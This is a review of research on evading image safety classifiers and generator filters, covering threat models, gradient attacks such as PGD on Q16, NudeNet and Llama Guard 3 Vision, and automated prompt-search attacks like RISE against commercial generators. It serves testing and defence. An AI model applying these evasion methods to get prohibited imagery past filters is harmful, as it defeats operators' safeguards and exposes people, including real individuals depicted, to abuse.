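A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and controls, and what resources they have. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim that a filter is robust is either impossible or trivial to disprove. It is trivial if the attacker has no limits, because such an attacker could always replace the filter's code.

| What the attacker has | Where this is realistic | What it allows |
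|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the filter, including its weights | Filters that anyone can download, such as the safety checker and Q16 | Calculating how a change to the picture would affect the score, and testing in private without limit |
| Accept-or-reject replies only | Most hosted services | Learning a little from each attempt, while the operator can record them all |
| A similar model to practise on | Hosted filters that resemble a public classifier | Preparing in private, then sending only the most promising images to the real filter |

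An attacker can practise on a similar model because an image that fools one classifier often fools another, even if their designs and training data differ. The risk is probably greater when both classifiers are built on the same version of CLIP, since they start from the same embeddings.

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that Rando and colleagues cited when they criticised the safety checker's hidden concepts. A defence can still depend on a small secret, as encryption depends on a key, if the defender can easily replace the secret and nobody can work it out by querying the system. The hidden concepts meet neither condition, because researchers easily recovered most of them and the developers can't replace them in copies people have already downloaded.

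A filter that withstands an attacker with full knowledge of it should also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse isn't necessarily true. Qu and colleagues didn't test GPT-4V on altered images because their attacks needed gradients, which show how the output changes with each pixel, and OpenAI doesn't release them. GPT-4V's absence from those results therefore isn't evidence that it is robust.

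### What an attempt costs

On a hosted service, a blocked attempt usually costs more than a successful one because it can lead to a suspended account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, express the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

An attacker sends Q_total images, and the filter flags Q_flagged of them. Each image costs the attacker c₀, and each flagged image costs an additional c_flagged. If c₀ is one cent and c_flagged is five dollars, an attack that sends 300 images and has 200 flagged costs $1,003, while one that sends 2,000 and has 40 flagged costs $220. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore want researchers to report both Q_total and Q_flagged. In the existing attacks they examined, the classifier flagged at least half of the images.

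Account monitoring helps a filter because suspending accounts quickly raises c_flagged and may stop an attacker long before the twentieth attempt. For a downloaded filter, c_flagged is zero because there is no account to suspend.

### Prompts, uploads and pixels

An attacker who controls only the prompt can't set individual pixels, so they have to find a prompt that makes the generator produce a prohibited image that the checker passes. Rando and colleagues tested the safety checker this way.

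Someone who uploads a picture for editing has more control, since part of the upload may survive in the result. But the service can check the upload first, and the generator then redraws some or all of it, which may destroy any fine alterations.

An attacker has the most freedom when they control the final pixels. Qu and colleagues assumed this control in their robustness tests, which made small changes to finished images. The assumption fits a social media site that screens what people post, but not a hosted generator, where the filter checks the picture before the user receives it. A user could alter the picture after downloading it, but that would help only against another filter elsewhere, since the picture has already passed the generator's filter.

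Researchers disagree about how much tests with small alterations reveal. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need their changes to be invisible and couldn't find a convincing one. People who want to see a prohibited picture will put up with an obvious border or an odd crop. Carlini and colleagues agree that resisting small changes doesn't prove a classifier is secure, but they argue that a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, who have more options. This argument is convincing for a site that accepts uploads but weaker for a hosted generator, because an attacker who can only write prompts may be unable to produce the alterations that fooled the classifier.

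### Why the tester has to know the defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker constructs after the defence is complete, knowing how it works and limited only by the threat model. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker has to be allowed to respond to the new version.

Gilmer and colleagues explain why a fixed collection of attacks can't replace adaptive ones. Any procedure that ignores the defence produces images from some fixed distribution, and a developer can train the filter on samples from it. The filter's score on such samples is another average, taken over more unusual images. Carlini and colleagues call a defence's success against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient".

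Researchers learned this from a series of failed defences, which *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner showed that adaptive attackers could evade all ten detectors of adversarial examples they examined. The next year, researchers examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on disrupting the gradients that attackers use to choose their changes to an input. This made the usual attacks fail without removing the classifier's mistakes, and the researchers evaded all seven defences by finding those mistakes in other ways.

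Developers responded by testing their own defences adaptively. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share doing so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented all 13 of the recent defences they examined from leading conferences, although developers had tested almost all of them adaptively. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the 13 aren't a random sample. The developers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other team didn't reply.

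The developers' own tests had often failed because they reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those the developers had tried. They focused on understanding each defence and finding the part it depended on. No single attack would have worked on all 13 defences, so they conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing. Adaptive attackers have also often defeated recent defences for language models whose developers had reported almost no successful attacks.

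Developers who test their own defence have a conflict of interest. After months of building it, they have to try as hard as they can to break it, and they may not want to investigate a failed attack because failure is what they hoped for. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks often fail because the tester made a correctable mistake in applying them.

Some companies now test adaptively as well. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google's team tailored attacks to each of its defences against malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The team considers fixed attacks a useful baseline but thinks they are likely to overstate how well a defence works.

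### If most users never adapt

Most people who use an image generator never try to evade its filter, so an operator might reasonably care more about average error rates than about resisting evasion. Suppose ordinary use produces 10,000 prohibited images a week and the filter misses 5% of them, or 500. If 50 persistent users each make 20 attempts, and each user has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, about 32 of them will succeed. Based on these numbers alone, the operator should work on reducing the 500 misses from ordinary use.

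Making a filter harder to evade can also make it worse at its ordinary work. Let q be the share of cases that involve an attacker, c the increase in the error rate on ordinary images and g the reduction in the error rate under attack. If all errors matter equally, the more resistant filter is better only when q × g is greater than (1 − q) × c, or

q > c / (c + g)

If c is 1 percentage point and g is 20, attackers have to account for at least 4.8% of cases. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a real comparison of image classifiers in which the break-even share was 7.1%. Ian Goodfellow, a coauthor, argues in the same paper that it is usually too optimistic to assume attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume they always are.

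But the initial number of attackers can be a poor guide to how many evasions later succeed. One skilled person can publish a method that others copy without understanding the filter. If 2,000 people each tried a shared method once and it worked half the time, they would get 1,000 prohibited images through, twice the ordinary misses in the example. Methods can also carry over between subjects, as Kharlapenko and colleagues found when they reused attack strategies in new scenarios. Simple attacks need no expertise. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from people who had fooled a phone app for recognising hot dogs, apparently for fun.

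Some errors also do more harm than others. A nude image that the user didn't ask for is unpleasant, but a sexual image of a real classmate can do lasting harm, and the person who wants it has a reason to keep trying. If one such image is as bad as 100 ordinary misses, the 32 successful evasions outweigh the 500 ordinary misses. With c and g as before, weighting errors under attack 100 times as heavily also lowers the break-even share from 4.8% to about 0.05%.

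The false-negative rate is the right measure for estimating how much prohibited material ordinary users will see, or for comparing filters meant to catch prohibited images that a generator produces by accident. An operator who claims that people can't obtain a certain kind of image needs evidence from adaptive attacks with a stated budget. This evidence matters most where a single successful attack would be serious or the method could spread.

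Many users fall between these cases, such as someone who rewords a blocked request a few times without much thought. A filter could protect well against them without withstanding every attack. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposes training classifiers to withstand most alterations instead of all of them, which takes less computing time and loses less accuracy on unaltered inputs. That may be enough to stop these users, but a determined attacker would look for the alterations that still fool the classifier.

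## How do classifiers fare on images altered to fool them?

Most of the classifiers tested fail almost completely against an attacker who knows their weights and can slightly change every pixel. In *UnsafeBench*, random noise did not change the correct classifications made by the Stable Diffusion safety checker and Q16, but deliberately chosen changes within the same size limit reversed nearly all of them. Vision-language models did better, though the attacks on them may not have been as strong as possible. The results matter most for platforms that screen uploads and least for hosted generators, whose users can't directly change the pixels that the filter checks.

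### Chosen changes and random noise

In the standard test, the tester can change each colour value in an image by at most a fixed amount, ε. Qu and colleagues set ε to 0.01. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that is about 2.5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file's colour range, a change most people wouldn't notice. The tester uses the classifier's gradients to choose changes that raise its error, then compares their effect with that of random noise under the same limit.

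A simplified calculation shows why the two can have such different effects. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's n colour values by a weight of size w, some positive and some negative, and adds up the results. If every change pushes the score in the same direction, the score moves by

n · w · ε

If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only

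√n · w · ε

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so the chosen changes move the score about √150,528 ≈ 388 times as far as the random ones. Real classifiers are more complicated than a weighted sum, but tiny changes can add up in much the same way.

Qu and colleagues used three well-known attacks. FGSM (the fast gradient sign method) changes all the pixel values in a single step, moving each in the direction that the gradient indicates will raise the error. PGD (projected gradient descent) takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient each time and staying within the limit. DeepFool also works in steps, but it searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's verdict.

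### The UnsafeBench results

For each of seven classifiers, Qu and colleagues drew 500 images that the classifier had labelled correctly, and repeated the draw three times. They assumed an attacker with full access to the weights and allowed PGD and DeepFool up to 100 steps. The table gives each classifier's robust accuracy on real images.

| Classifier | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Average |
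|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 1.000 | 0.497 | 0.002 | 0.170 | 0.417 |
| MultiHeaded | 1.000 | 0.707 | 0.001 | 0.321 | 0.507 |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.413 |
| LAION's NSFW detector | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.001 | 0.423 | 0.507 |
| NudeNet | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.000 | 0.092 | 0.299 |
| LLaVA | 0.945 | 0.784 | 0.712 | 0.458 | 0.725 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.995 | 0.621 | 0.472 | 0.163 | 0.563 |

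PGD reversed nearly all of the five conventional classifiers' predictions. It left many predictions of the two vision-language models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, unchanged, although random noise affected LLaVA more than any other classifier.

On AI-generated images, six of the seven classifiers had lower averages, by up to 10 percentage points, while InstructBLIP's rose from 0.563 to 0.634. Qu and colleagues found that classifiers tended to be less confident about generated images, which suggests these images were closer to the point where the verdict changes. For the conventional classifiers, the difference appears only under FGSM and DeepFool, because PGD reduced their accuracy to almost nothing on both kinds of image. Under PGD, LLaVA scored lower on generated images, at 0.587 compared with 0.712.

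### What the average hides

The safety checker's average of 0.413 overstates its resistance to an attacker who can choose which attack to use, because PGD alone defeated it on every image. The average also includes random noise, which isn't an attack but adds 0.25 to the score of any classifier that withstands it. If the researchers had added a second, equally harmless kind of noise, the checker's average would have risen to 0.53 without any change to the checker.

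Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as correctly classified only if the classifier gets it right under every attack. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), a note on testing software, explains why reporting only the most successful attack isn't enough. Suppose each of ten attacks fools the classifier on a different tenth of the images. Each attack succeeds only 10% of the time, but an attacker who tries all ten can succeed on every image.

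LLaVA scored 0.712 under PGD but 0.458 under DeepFool. FGSM and PGD may have succeeded on some of the images where DeepFool failed, so the share of images that survived every attack could be anywhere from zero to 46%.

The figures also suggest that PGD was weaker against LLaVA than it could have been. If the attacks used the same images, DeepFool succeeded within the limit on at least a quarter of them where PGD failed. PGD's 100 steps also achieved little more than FGSM's single step. Vision-language models are harder to attack in this way because they reply in text. Qu and colleagues had to aim for a particular reply and use a second language model to sort the replies into verdicts. But LLaVA uses CLIP to process images, and PGD defeated all four conventional classifiers built on CLIP. A better-designed attack might therefore fool LLaVA much more often than these results suggest.

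Qu and colleagues also conclude that building on a large pre-trained model makes a classifier more robust, partly because NudeNet, which they describe as trained from scratch, had the lowest average. The CLIP-based classifiers all did better than NudeNet under FGSM, and most did better under DeepFool. They were no better under PGD, so choosing one of them over NudeNet would give an operator little protection against an attacker who could use PGD.

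Researchers often use AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks that doesn't need tuning, to reduce the risk of relying on a badly chosen attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main benchmark for this kind of robustness. The *UnsafeBench* experiment didn't include it.

### Misses and false alarms in one number

Robust accuracy in *UnsafeBench* covers both unsafe images altered to make the classifier label them safe and safe images altered to make it label them unsafe. Only the first kind of alteration gets prohibited content past a filter, but the published results don't separate the two.

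This makes no difference for the safety checker under PGD, because an accuracy of zero means that both kinds of change always worked. It matters a lot for LLaVA, whose accuracy of 0.712 on 500 images means 144 errors. Suppose 200 of those images were unsafe and 300 were safe. If all the errors were on unsafe images, LLaVA missed 72% of them. If all the errors were on safe images, it caught every unsafe image but wrongly flagged 48% of the safe ones.

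Robust accuracy can also mislead because it is measured only on images that the classifier labelled correctly before they were altered. A program that labels every image unsafe would have a perfect robust accuracy of 1.000, because it would start with only the unsafe images and its label would never change. Each classifier also had its own set of starting images, so one that could recognise only obvious cases would have had an easier test. Robust accuracy therefore needs to appear alongside the ordinary error rates.

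*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports the two kinds of error separately. The researchers attacked LAION's detector and simple detectors that give a picture the label of its closest match in a labelled collection. One of these simple detectors used a version of CLIP that was trained further on altered images so that small changes would have less effect, a method called adversarial training. The limit was 8/255, about three times the one in *UnsafeBench*. The attacker knew the CLIP model but not the classifier or labelled collection that used its embeddings.

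| Detector | Unsafe images caught, before → after alteration | Safe images passed, before → after alteration |
|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 99.6% → 28.2% | 98.2% → 13.1% |
| Ordinary CLIP with labelled images | 99.4% → 4.2% | 95.4% → 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained CLIP with labelled images | 98.4% → 82.8% | 92.2% → 56.4% |
| LAION's detector and adversarially trained CLIP together | 99.8% → 91.0% | 89.6% → 9.3% |

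LAION's detector lost most of its ability to catch unsafe images even though the attacker had never seen its final layers. This supports the earlier concern that filters built on the same public CLIP model share a weakness. The detector caught none of the altered unsafe images when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

The last row shows why a single accuracy figure isn't enough. The combined detector caught 91% of altered unsafe images but wrongly flagged about the same share of altered safe ones. With equal numbers of each, its robust accuracy would be about 50%, the same as random guessing. An operator concerned only about evasion might still want it, if they could accept false positives on unaltered images rising from 1.8% to 10.4%.

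### PerspectiveVision

Qu and colleagues built their own classifier, PerspectiveVision, to improve on the ones they had tested. The best version is LLaVA fine-tuned on 80% of the *UnsafeBench* images using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. PerspectiveVision labels each image safe or unsafe and gives the category of any violation. Its F1 score was 0.844 on the remaining 20% of the images and averaged 0.836 on five other collections, slightly above GPT-4V's average.

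Its robustness results are much better than those of the original LLaVA:

| Test images | Random noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *UnsafeBench* test images | 0.986 | 0.960 | 0.926 | 0.936 | 0.952 |
| MultiHeaded's AI-generated images | 0.966 | 0.912 | 0.886 | 0.884 | 0.912 |

Qu and colleagues tested PerspectiveVision with the same three attacks and the same limit as before. They didn't report an attack designed for it, so these results don't show how it would do against an adaptive attacker. Even the lowest figures, 0.926 and 0.884, would be impressive if they held up against stronger attacks.

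One reason to doubt this result is that the training used ordinary labelled images, with none altered to fool the model, and such training doesn't usually provide this much protection. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, ordinary LoRA training left CLIP's accuracy under small pixel changes below 2%, though on a different task (judging which of two pictures is more like a third) and with a somewhat larger limit on the changes. Qu and colleagues credit the variety of AI-generated images in their training data, but they didn't test that explanation separately. The training may instead have made the model so confident that its gradients became less useful to the standard attacks, as happened with several earlier defences that researchers later broke.

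A few simple checks could help show whether a classifier is robust or the attack on it was weak. The researchers who trained the more robust CLIP models raised the limit on how much the attack could change an image until accuracy fell to zero, as it should when the limit is high enough. They also found that extra attack steps made little difference and that an attack without gradients did no better. Qu and colleagues report no such checks for PerspectiveVision, so its robustness result is promising but still needs an independent test.

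### Newer vision-language classifiers

Developers have since trained vision-language models specifically for safety, and these can fail in the same way. Chi and colleagues used PGD, with full access to the weights, to attack Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision on 100 harmful conversations that included an image. The share of harmful prompts that the model judged safe rose from 21% to 70% when pixel changes were limited to 8/255, and to 82% when they were unlimited.

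The model did much better when it judged a chatbot's reply as well as the user's prompt. Altering the image raised misses from 6% to 22%, or to 27% with no limit on the alteration. The model seems to have relied mainly on the text of the reply, which altering the image didn't change. A filter that checks only a generated picture has no such text, so the results for prompts alone are probably the better guide, although those prompts contained text too.

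Chi and colleagues tested only whether harmful content could pass as safe. They thought making safe content look harmful "does not seem to be a useful goal". Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) disagree. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, they describe an attacker, perhaps a competitor, who posts altered but harmless-looking pictures online. When other people upload these pictures to an editing service, its filter blocks the pictures, and the users lose trust in the service.

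Shi and colleagues tried to make four safety classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 Vision and two versions of LlavaGuard, flag harmless pictures. The attacker had each model's weights but didn't know what text users would send with the pictures. With pixel changes limited to 8/255, between 70% and 81% of attempts succeeded. Compressing the altered pictures as JPEGs, as many websites do, only lowered the success rate against Llama Guard from 78% to 71%, and two kinds of blurring lowered it to 67% and 61%.

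Images altered to fool one of the four classifiers fooled the others less than 4% of the time, which Shi and colleagues attribute to differences in how the models process images. This favors operators who keep their classifier private, but the evidence is limited because the researchers weren't trying to fool several models at once. They considered low transfer an advantage, since a competitor wouldn't want the pictures to disrupt its own filter. The attack on LAION's detector shows that an attacker who knows only the underlying CLIP model can still do a lot of damage.

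### Where the threat is realistic

These tests assume the attacker controls the pixels the classifier sees, and most also assume the attacker knows its weights. Whether these assumptions are realistic depends on how an operator uses the classifier.

| Use of the classifier | Can the attacker choose the pixels? | Can the attacker know the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening uploads with a public classifier | Yes | Yes |
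| Screening uploads with a private classifier | Yes | Usually not, though a similar public model may help |
| Filtering web images for a training set with a public classifier | Yes, by posting altered images online | Yes |
| Checking the output of a hosted generator | No | Only if the operator uses a public classifier |

The match is closest for a platform that screens uploads with a classifier anyone can download. The platform may resize or compress each upload first, but the JPEG results suggest that this won't reliably remove the alterations.

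Altered images could also end up in training sets, which is a less obvious risk. LAION used its detector, along with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material, when it removed about 176 million images from its largest collection. The researchers who attacked the detector point out that altered images could get past it into future versions of the collection. Developers who trained on those versions would then have prohibited material in a dataset they believed was filtered.

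Keeping a classifier private stops attackers from calculating its gradients, but doesn't necessarily protect it from altered images. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) found in *Old Tricks, New Models* that simple image changes, made without any knowledge of the models, got some prohibited images past all three commercial moderation services they tested.

A hosted generator's filter checks the picture before the user can alter it. Even if the operator uses the safety checker, whose weights are public, its accuracy of zero under PGD doesn't mean that a user could get every prohibited picture past it. The user would need a prompt that made the generator produce the right pattern of tiny changes, and the experiments don't show that such a prompt exists. The perfect score under random noise isn't a reliable guide either, since two pictures from the same prompt can differ in their whole composition.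 The painted styles and grids that Qu and colleagues tested are more relevant here, because a prompt can produce them.

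## How often do attacks on whole image generators succeed?

In the most carefully checked recent test, an automated attack produced explicit nudity with 13.3% of its prompts on one commercial image generator, 9.5% on another and 3.3% on a third. A retest of newer versions in October 2026 found rates of 20.7% and 7.8%. Some earlier studies reported success rates close to 100%, but many of them attacked weaker systems or judged the images with a classifier that was often wrong.

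### When a classifier is the judge

Attack studies can produce thousands of images, and many researchers use NudeNet, Q16 or LAION's detector to identify which ones are prohibited. The classifier's mistakes therefore affect the reported success rate.

Kharlapenko and colleagues labelled about 1,300 images from their own attack runs by hand as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation. They counted only explicit violations as successes, then compared their labels with the verdicts of several automated judges.

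The table covers nudity on GPT-Image-2, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0. People judged 21 of the 64 images explicit. The counts follow from the researchers' published precision and recall.

| Judge | Images flagged | Flagged images that were explicit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| NudeNet | 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| LAION's NSFW detector | 19 | 12 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
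| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| InternVL2 | About 60 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22 | 15 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The true share of explicit images in this set is 33%. It would be 8% according to Q16's labels and about 94% according to those of InternVL2, an open vision-language model. Two teams using these classifiers on the same images could publish success rates that differ more than tenfold. InternVL2 flagged nearly every image, so its precision is no better than if it had flagged them all.

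Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model given detailed written criteria, would have produced a rate of 34%. That is almost exactly right, but only because its seven false positives nearly cancelled its six misses. With just 21 explicit images, each one changes a judge's recall by about five percentage points, so small differences between judges mean little.

The safety checker's F1 score here is 0.07, compared with 0.73 on AI-generated sexual images in *UnsafeBench*. The score here is probably lower because these images had already passed OpenAI's own filters, which would have removed the obvious cases. On Leonardo.ai, an image platform where the attack succeeded far more often, the safety checker scored 0.77. A judge therefore has to be better than the filter under test, or it may miss the same images.

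No fixed correction would repair these errors, because they change from one generator to the next. Q16's recall on nudity was 0.87 on Leonardo.ai, 0.57 on DALL·E 3 and 0.09 on Nano Banana 2, one of Google's image models. Poor recall on nudity isn't surprising for a classifier trained on almost no sexual images. On graphic violence from GPT-Image-2, which is closer to its training data, Q16 caught all 20 violent images but also flagged about 50 of the other 59. (For NudeNet, the paper's text gives a recall of 4–8% on well-defended systems, while its table shows 5–24%. The figures here follow the table.)

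Vision-language judges can also be unreliable. Gemini gives each image a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.7 or more as a violation. On a larger set of 582 sexual images, 37% of which people had judged explicit, that threshold would have produced a success rate of about 45%, while a threshold of 0.8 would have produced about 15%. GPT-4.1 declined to score about 40% of these images, and excluding them could badly distort a result if they were the most explicit ones. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, which used a large synthetic image set, reports that classifiers including GPT-4o and Gemini misclassified between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content.

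The human labels have limits too. The annotators were members of the research team and had little written guidance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.46 to 0.57 on nudity, about the same as in *UnsafeBench*, and only 0.24 on hateful images. This is one reason the researchers used nudity for their main comparison.

### Rescoring earlier attacks

Kharlapenko and colleagues reran three automated attacks from earlier research, using the same kind of judge as each original study, then rescored the resulting images with Gemini. All three attacks learn from the judge, which rewards images it classifies as prohibited.

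| Attack | Generator | Success according to the original kind of judge | Success according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | FLUX.2 with a lenient filter | 100% | 0% |
| FGPI | FLUX.2 with a lenient filter | 55 of 75 prompts (73%) | 5 of 75 prompts (7%) |
| RPG-RT | DALL·E 3 | 17 of 33 prompts (52%) | 3 of 990 images (0.3%) |

An attack that learns from a faulty judge can end up exploiting its errors. If NudeNet misclassifies a harmless picture as nudity, the attack gets the same reward as for a real violation, and harmless pictures are much easier to get past a filter. The attack then produces more of them, and its measured success rises even though the generator is no less safe.

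The fall in the last row looks steeper than it was, because the first figure counts prompts and the second counts images. Three images can come from at most three prompts, so RPG-RT succeeded with at most 9% of its 33 prompts, which is still far below 52%.

The RPG-RT paper originally reported a success rate of 31% on DALL·E 3. This is the main example behind Kharlapenko and colleagues' conclusion that methods with reported rates of up to roughly 30% fall to near zero on current systems. The original figure may have been more accurate when it was published, since companies update their filters and block prompts that have become known. The reruns also didn't reproduce the original tests exactly. FGPI's code was unreleased, so Kharlapenko and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description. For RPG-RT, they had the code but not the ten hand-picked prompts used in the original test.

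Some success rates fell because the target was stronger, not because of judge errors. The researchers also reproduced three older attacks, which succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on older open-weight generators, close to their published rates. On DALL·E 3, all three scored 0%, both with their own judges and with human reviewers.

A bad judge can weaken an attack as well as make it look stronger. When the researchers used Gemini to reward the three attacks in the table, the share of images that Gemini counted as violations rose from 0% to 13.0% for Curiosity, from 2.9% to 8.3% for FGPI and from 0.3% to 1.7% for RPG-RT. An operator who tested a generator with the original versions of these attacks and then had people check the images would have found few violations and might have wrongly concluded that the generator was hard to attack.

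### Rates that people have checked

Kharlapenko and colleagues then tested their own attack, RISE, on commercial generators. They work for White Circle, which Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) describes as an AI security company. RISE needs only the access of an ordinary paying customer. It uses an openly available language model to write prompts and an automated judge's scores to improve later ones.

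The attack could make up to 2,500 image requests to search for approaches that worked, and another 1,500 to use the five best. It tried each prompt three times, and the researchers counted a prompt as successful if at least one of the three images was explicit. The table gives the share of successful prompts for nudity.

| Generator | Search stage, checked by people | Second stage, according to Gemini | Second stage, checked by people |
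|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 5.7% | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 1.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |

Even with a judge the researchers had carefully tuned, the automated success rate on DALL·E 3 was nearly twice the human-checked one. The human-checked rates may be slightly low because the researchers used Gemini to select images for review, and Gemini misses some explicit ones. These rates also exclude borderline images, which a company's policy might prohibit.

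If the three tries were independent, a success rate of 3.3% per prompt would mean about 1.1% per image, and 13.3% would mean about 4.7%.

The paper gives no margins of error for these rates. A budget of 1,500 requests allows about 500 prompts, which would put the 95% range at roughly 2% to 5% for GPT-Image-2 and 11% to 17% for DALL·E 3. The real uncertainty is larger because all the second-stage prompts came from the same five approaches, so one lucky find during the search could raise the overall rate.

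The final rates also leave out the requests made during the search. Across both stages, the attack on GPT-Image-2 probably made about 140 image requests for each successful prompt, compared with fewer than 40 on DALL·E 3. This matters for account monitoring because, at the search stage's rate, an attacker who lost access to GPT-Image-2 after 100 requests would have had about a 40% chance of getting at least one explicit image. An attacker who had spare accounts, or who started with approaches someone else had already found, would do better.

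Leonardo.ai was much easier to attack, with a human-checked success rate of 40.1% in the search stage alone. Commercial image generators thus vary widely in how well they are protected.

The attack usually succeeded more often on subjects other than nudity. For these, the researchers mostly estimated the true success rate by multiplying the rate Gemini reported by its precision on a labelled sample. For example, Gemini judged 38.1% of graphic violence prompts successful on GPT-Image-2, and half of the images it flagged in the sample were real violations, so the estimated rate is 19.1%.

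| Subject | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

These estimates are much rougher than the ones for nudity. For hate and suicide on the two newer models, Gemini's precision comes from one person's labels on 30 high-scoring images per run. The attack on DALL·E 3 also used a different language model for self-injury and violence, so the first two rows aren't a fair comparison between generators. But GPT-Image-2 did worse on all four subjects than on nudity, and OpenAI's figures for Images 2.5 also show that its filters work best on sexual content.

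White Circle has a commercial interest in showing that existing safeguards are weak, and the team had reason to want its attack to beat the older ones. Team members also labelled the images. But their strict definition of success lowered their results, and they published both the automated and the human-checked rates. They plan to release the code and some of the judging criteria but not the successful prompts, so other researchers will be able to repeat the method but not check the images behind the 13.3%.

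### The October 2026 retest

OpenAI and Google released new image models after the original tests, and White Circle ran its attack on those too. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* gives the results:

| Company | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Nano Banana 2: 9.5% | Nano Banana 2.1: 20.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2: 3.3% | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare: 7.8% |

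Both rates more than doubled. Chance could account for some of the increase, since the search takes a different course each time. When Kharlapenko and colleagues ran the attack repeatedly on their own test system, the rates varied from about 3.7% to 5.6%. A doubling on both companies' models is larger than that variation, so the newer models are probably easier to attack this way.

White Circle hasn't established why, but Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports two guesses from the company. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, including an attacker's, or the developers may have put more effort into new abilities than into safeguards. The first could be true even if the filters were as good as before.

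OpenAI, by contrast, found no significant difference between Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 when it tested them on a fixed set of adversarial prompts. Its test used the Sunburst version of Images 2.5 and covered many policy areas, while White Circle attacked the Flare version and looked only for nudity. The results are compatible, because two models can do equally well on fixed prompts even if an attacker who searches for weaknesses would find more in one of them. OpenAI has since released Images 2.6, so neither result describes its current model.

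### How much of this is the output filter?

A success rate for a whole generator combines at least three things:

success rate = P(prompt passes) × P(model draws prohibited content) × P(output filter passes the image)

Each probability after the first covers only attempts that passed the previous stage. Two services could both have an attack success rate of 3% for different reasons. On one, half of the attacker's prompts pass the prompt filter, the model turns 20% of those into prohibited images, and the output filter misses 30% of the images (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03). On the other, 90% of the prompts pass, the model draws what the attacker wanted 90% of the time, and the output filter misses only 3.7% of the images (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.037 ≈ 0.03). The overall rate doesn't show that the second service's output filter misses prohibited images about one-eighth as often.

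The retest has the same problem. OpenAI built the safeguards for Images 2.5 on the same foundations as those for Images 2.0 and added more. But a model that draws prohibited content more readily could have raised the success rate even if the filters had improved.

Kharlapenko and colleagues tested FLUX.2 klein with OpenAI's moderation classifier on their own computers. To isolate the output filter's effect, they changed only the sexual-content score at which it blocked an image, from a lenient 0.85 to a strict 0.05. The table gives the share of images that Gemini counted as explicit.

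| Attack | Trained and tested at 0.85 | Trained at 0.85, tested at 0.05 | Trained and tested at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGPI with its original kind of reward | 2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| FGPI with Gemini's scores as the reward | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Curiosity with Gemini's scores as the reward | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |

The generator was the same throughout, so the stricter filter must account for the fall to zero in the middle column. Training the attacks against the strict filter didn't help either (last column), because they are trained on their own successful attempts and there were almost none. When the researchers collected training examples for FGPI, 1,444 requests at the lenient threshold produced 51 explicit images, while 1,550 at the strict one produced three.

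A strict threshold doesn't stop every attack. At a threshold of 0.05, RISE still succeeded with an average of 4.75% of its prompts, as judged by Gemini. The zeros show only that two particular attacks failed, and they are imprecise estimates. FGPI's test seems to have used about 375 images per condition, and if the true success rate were 0.8%, a test of that size would produce no successes about one time in 20.

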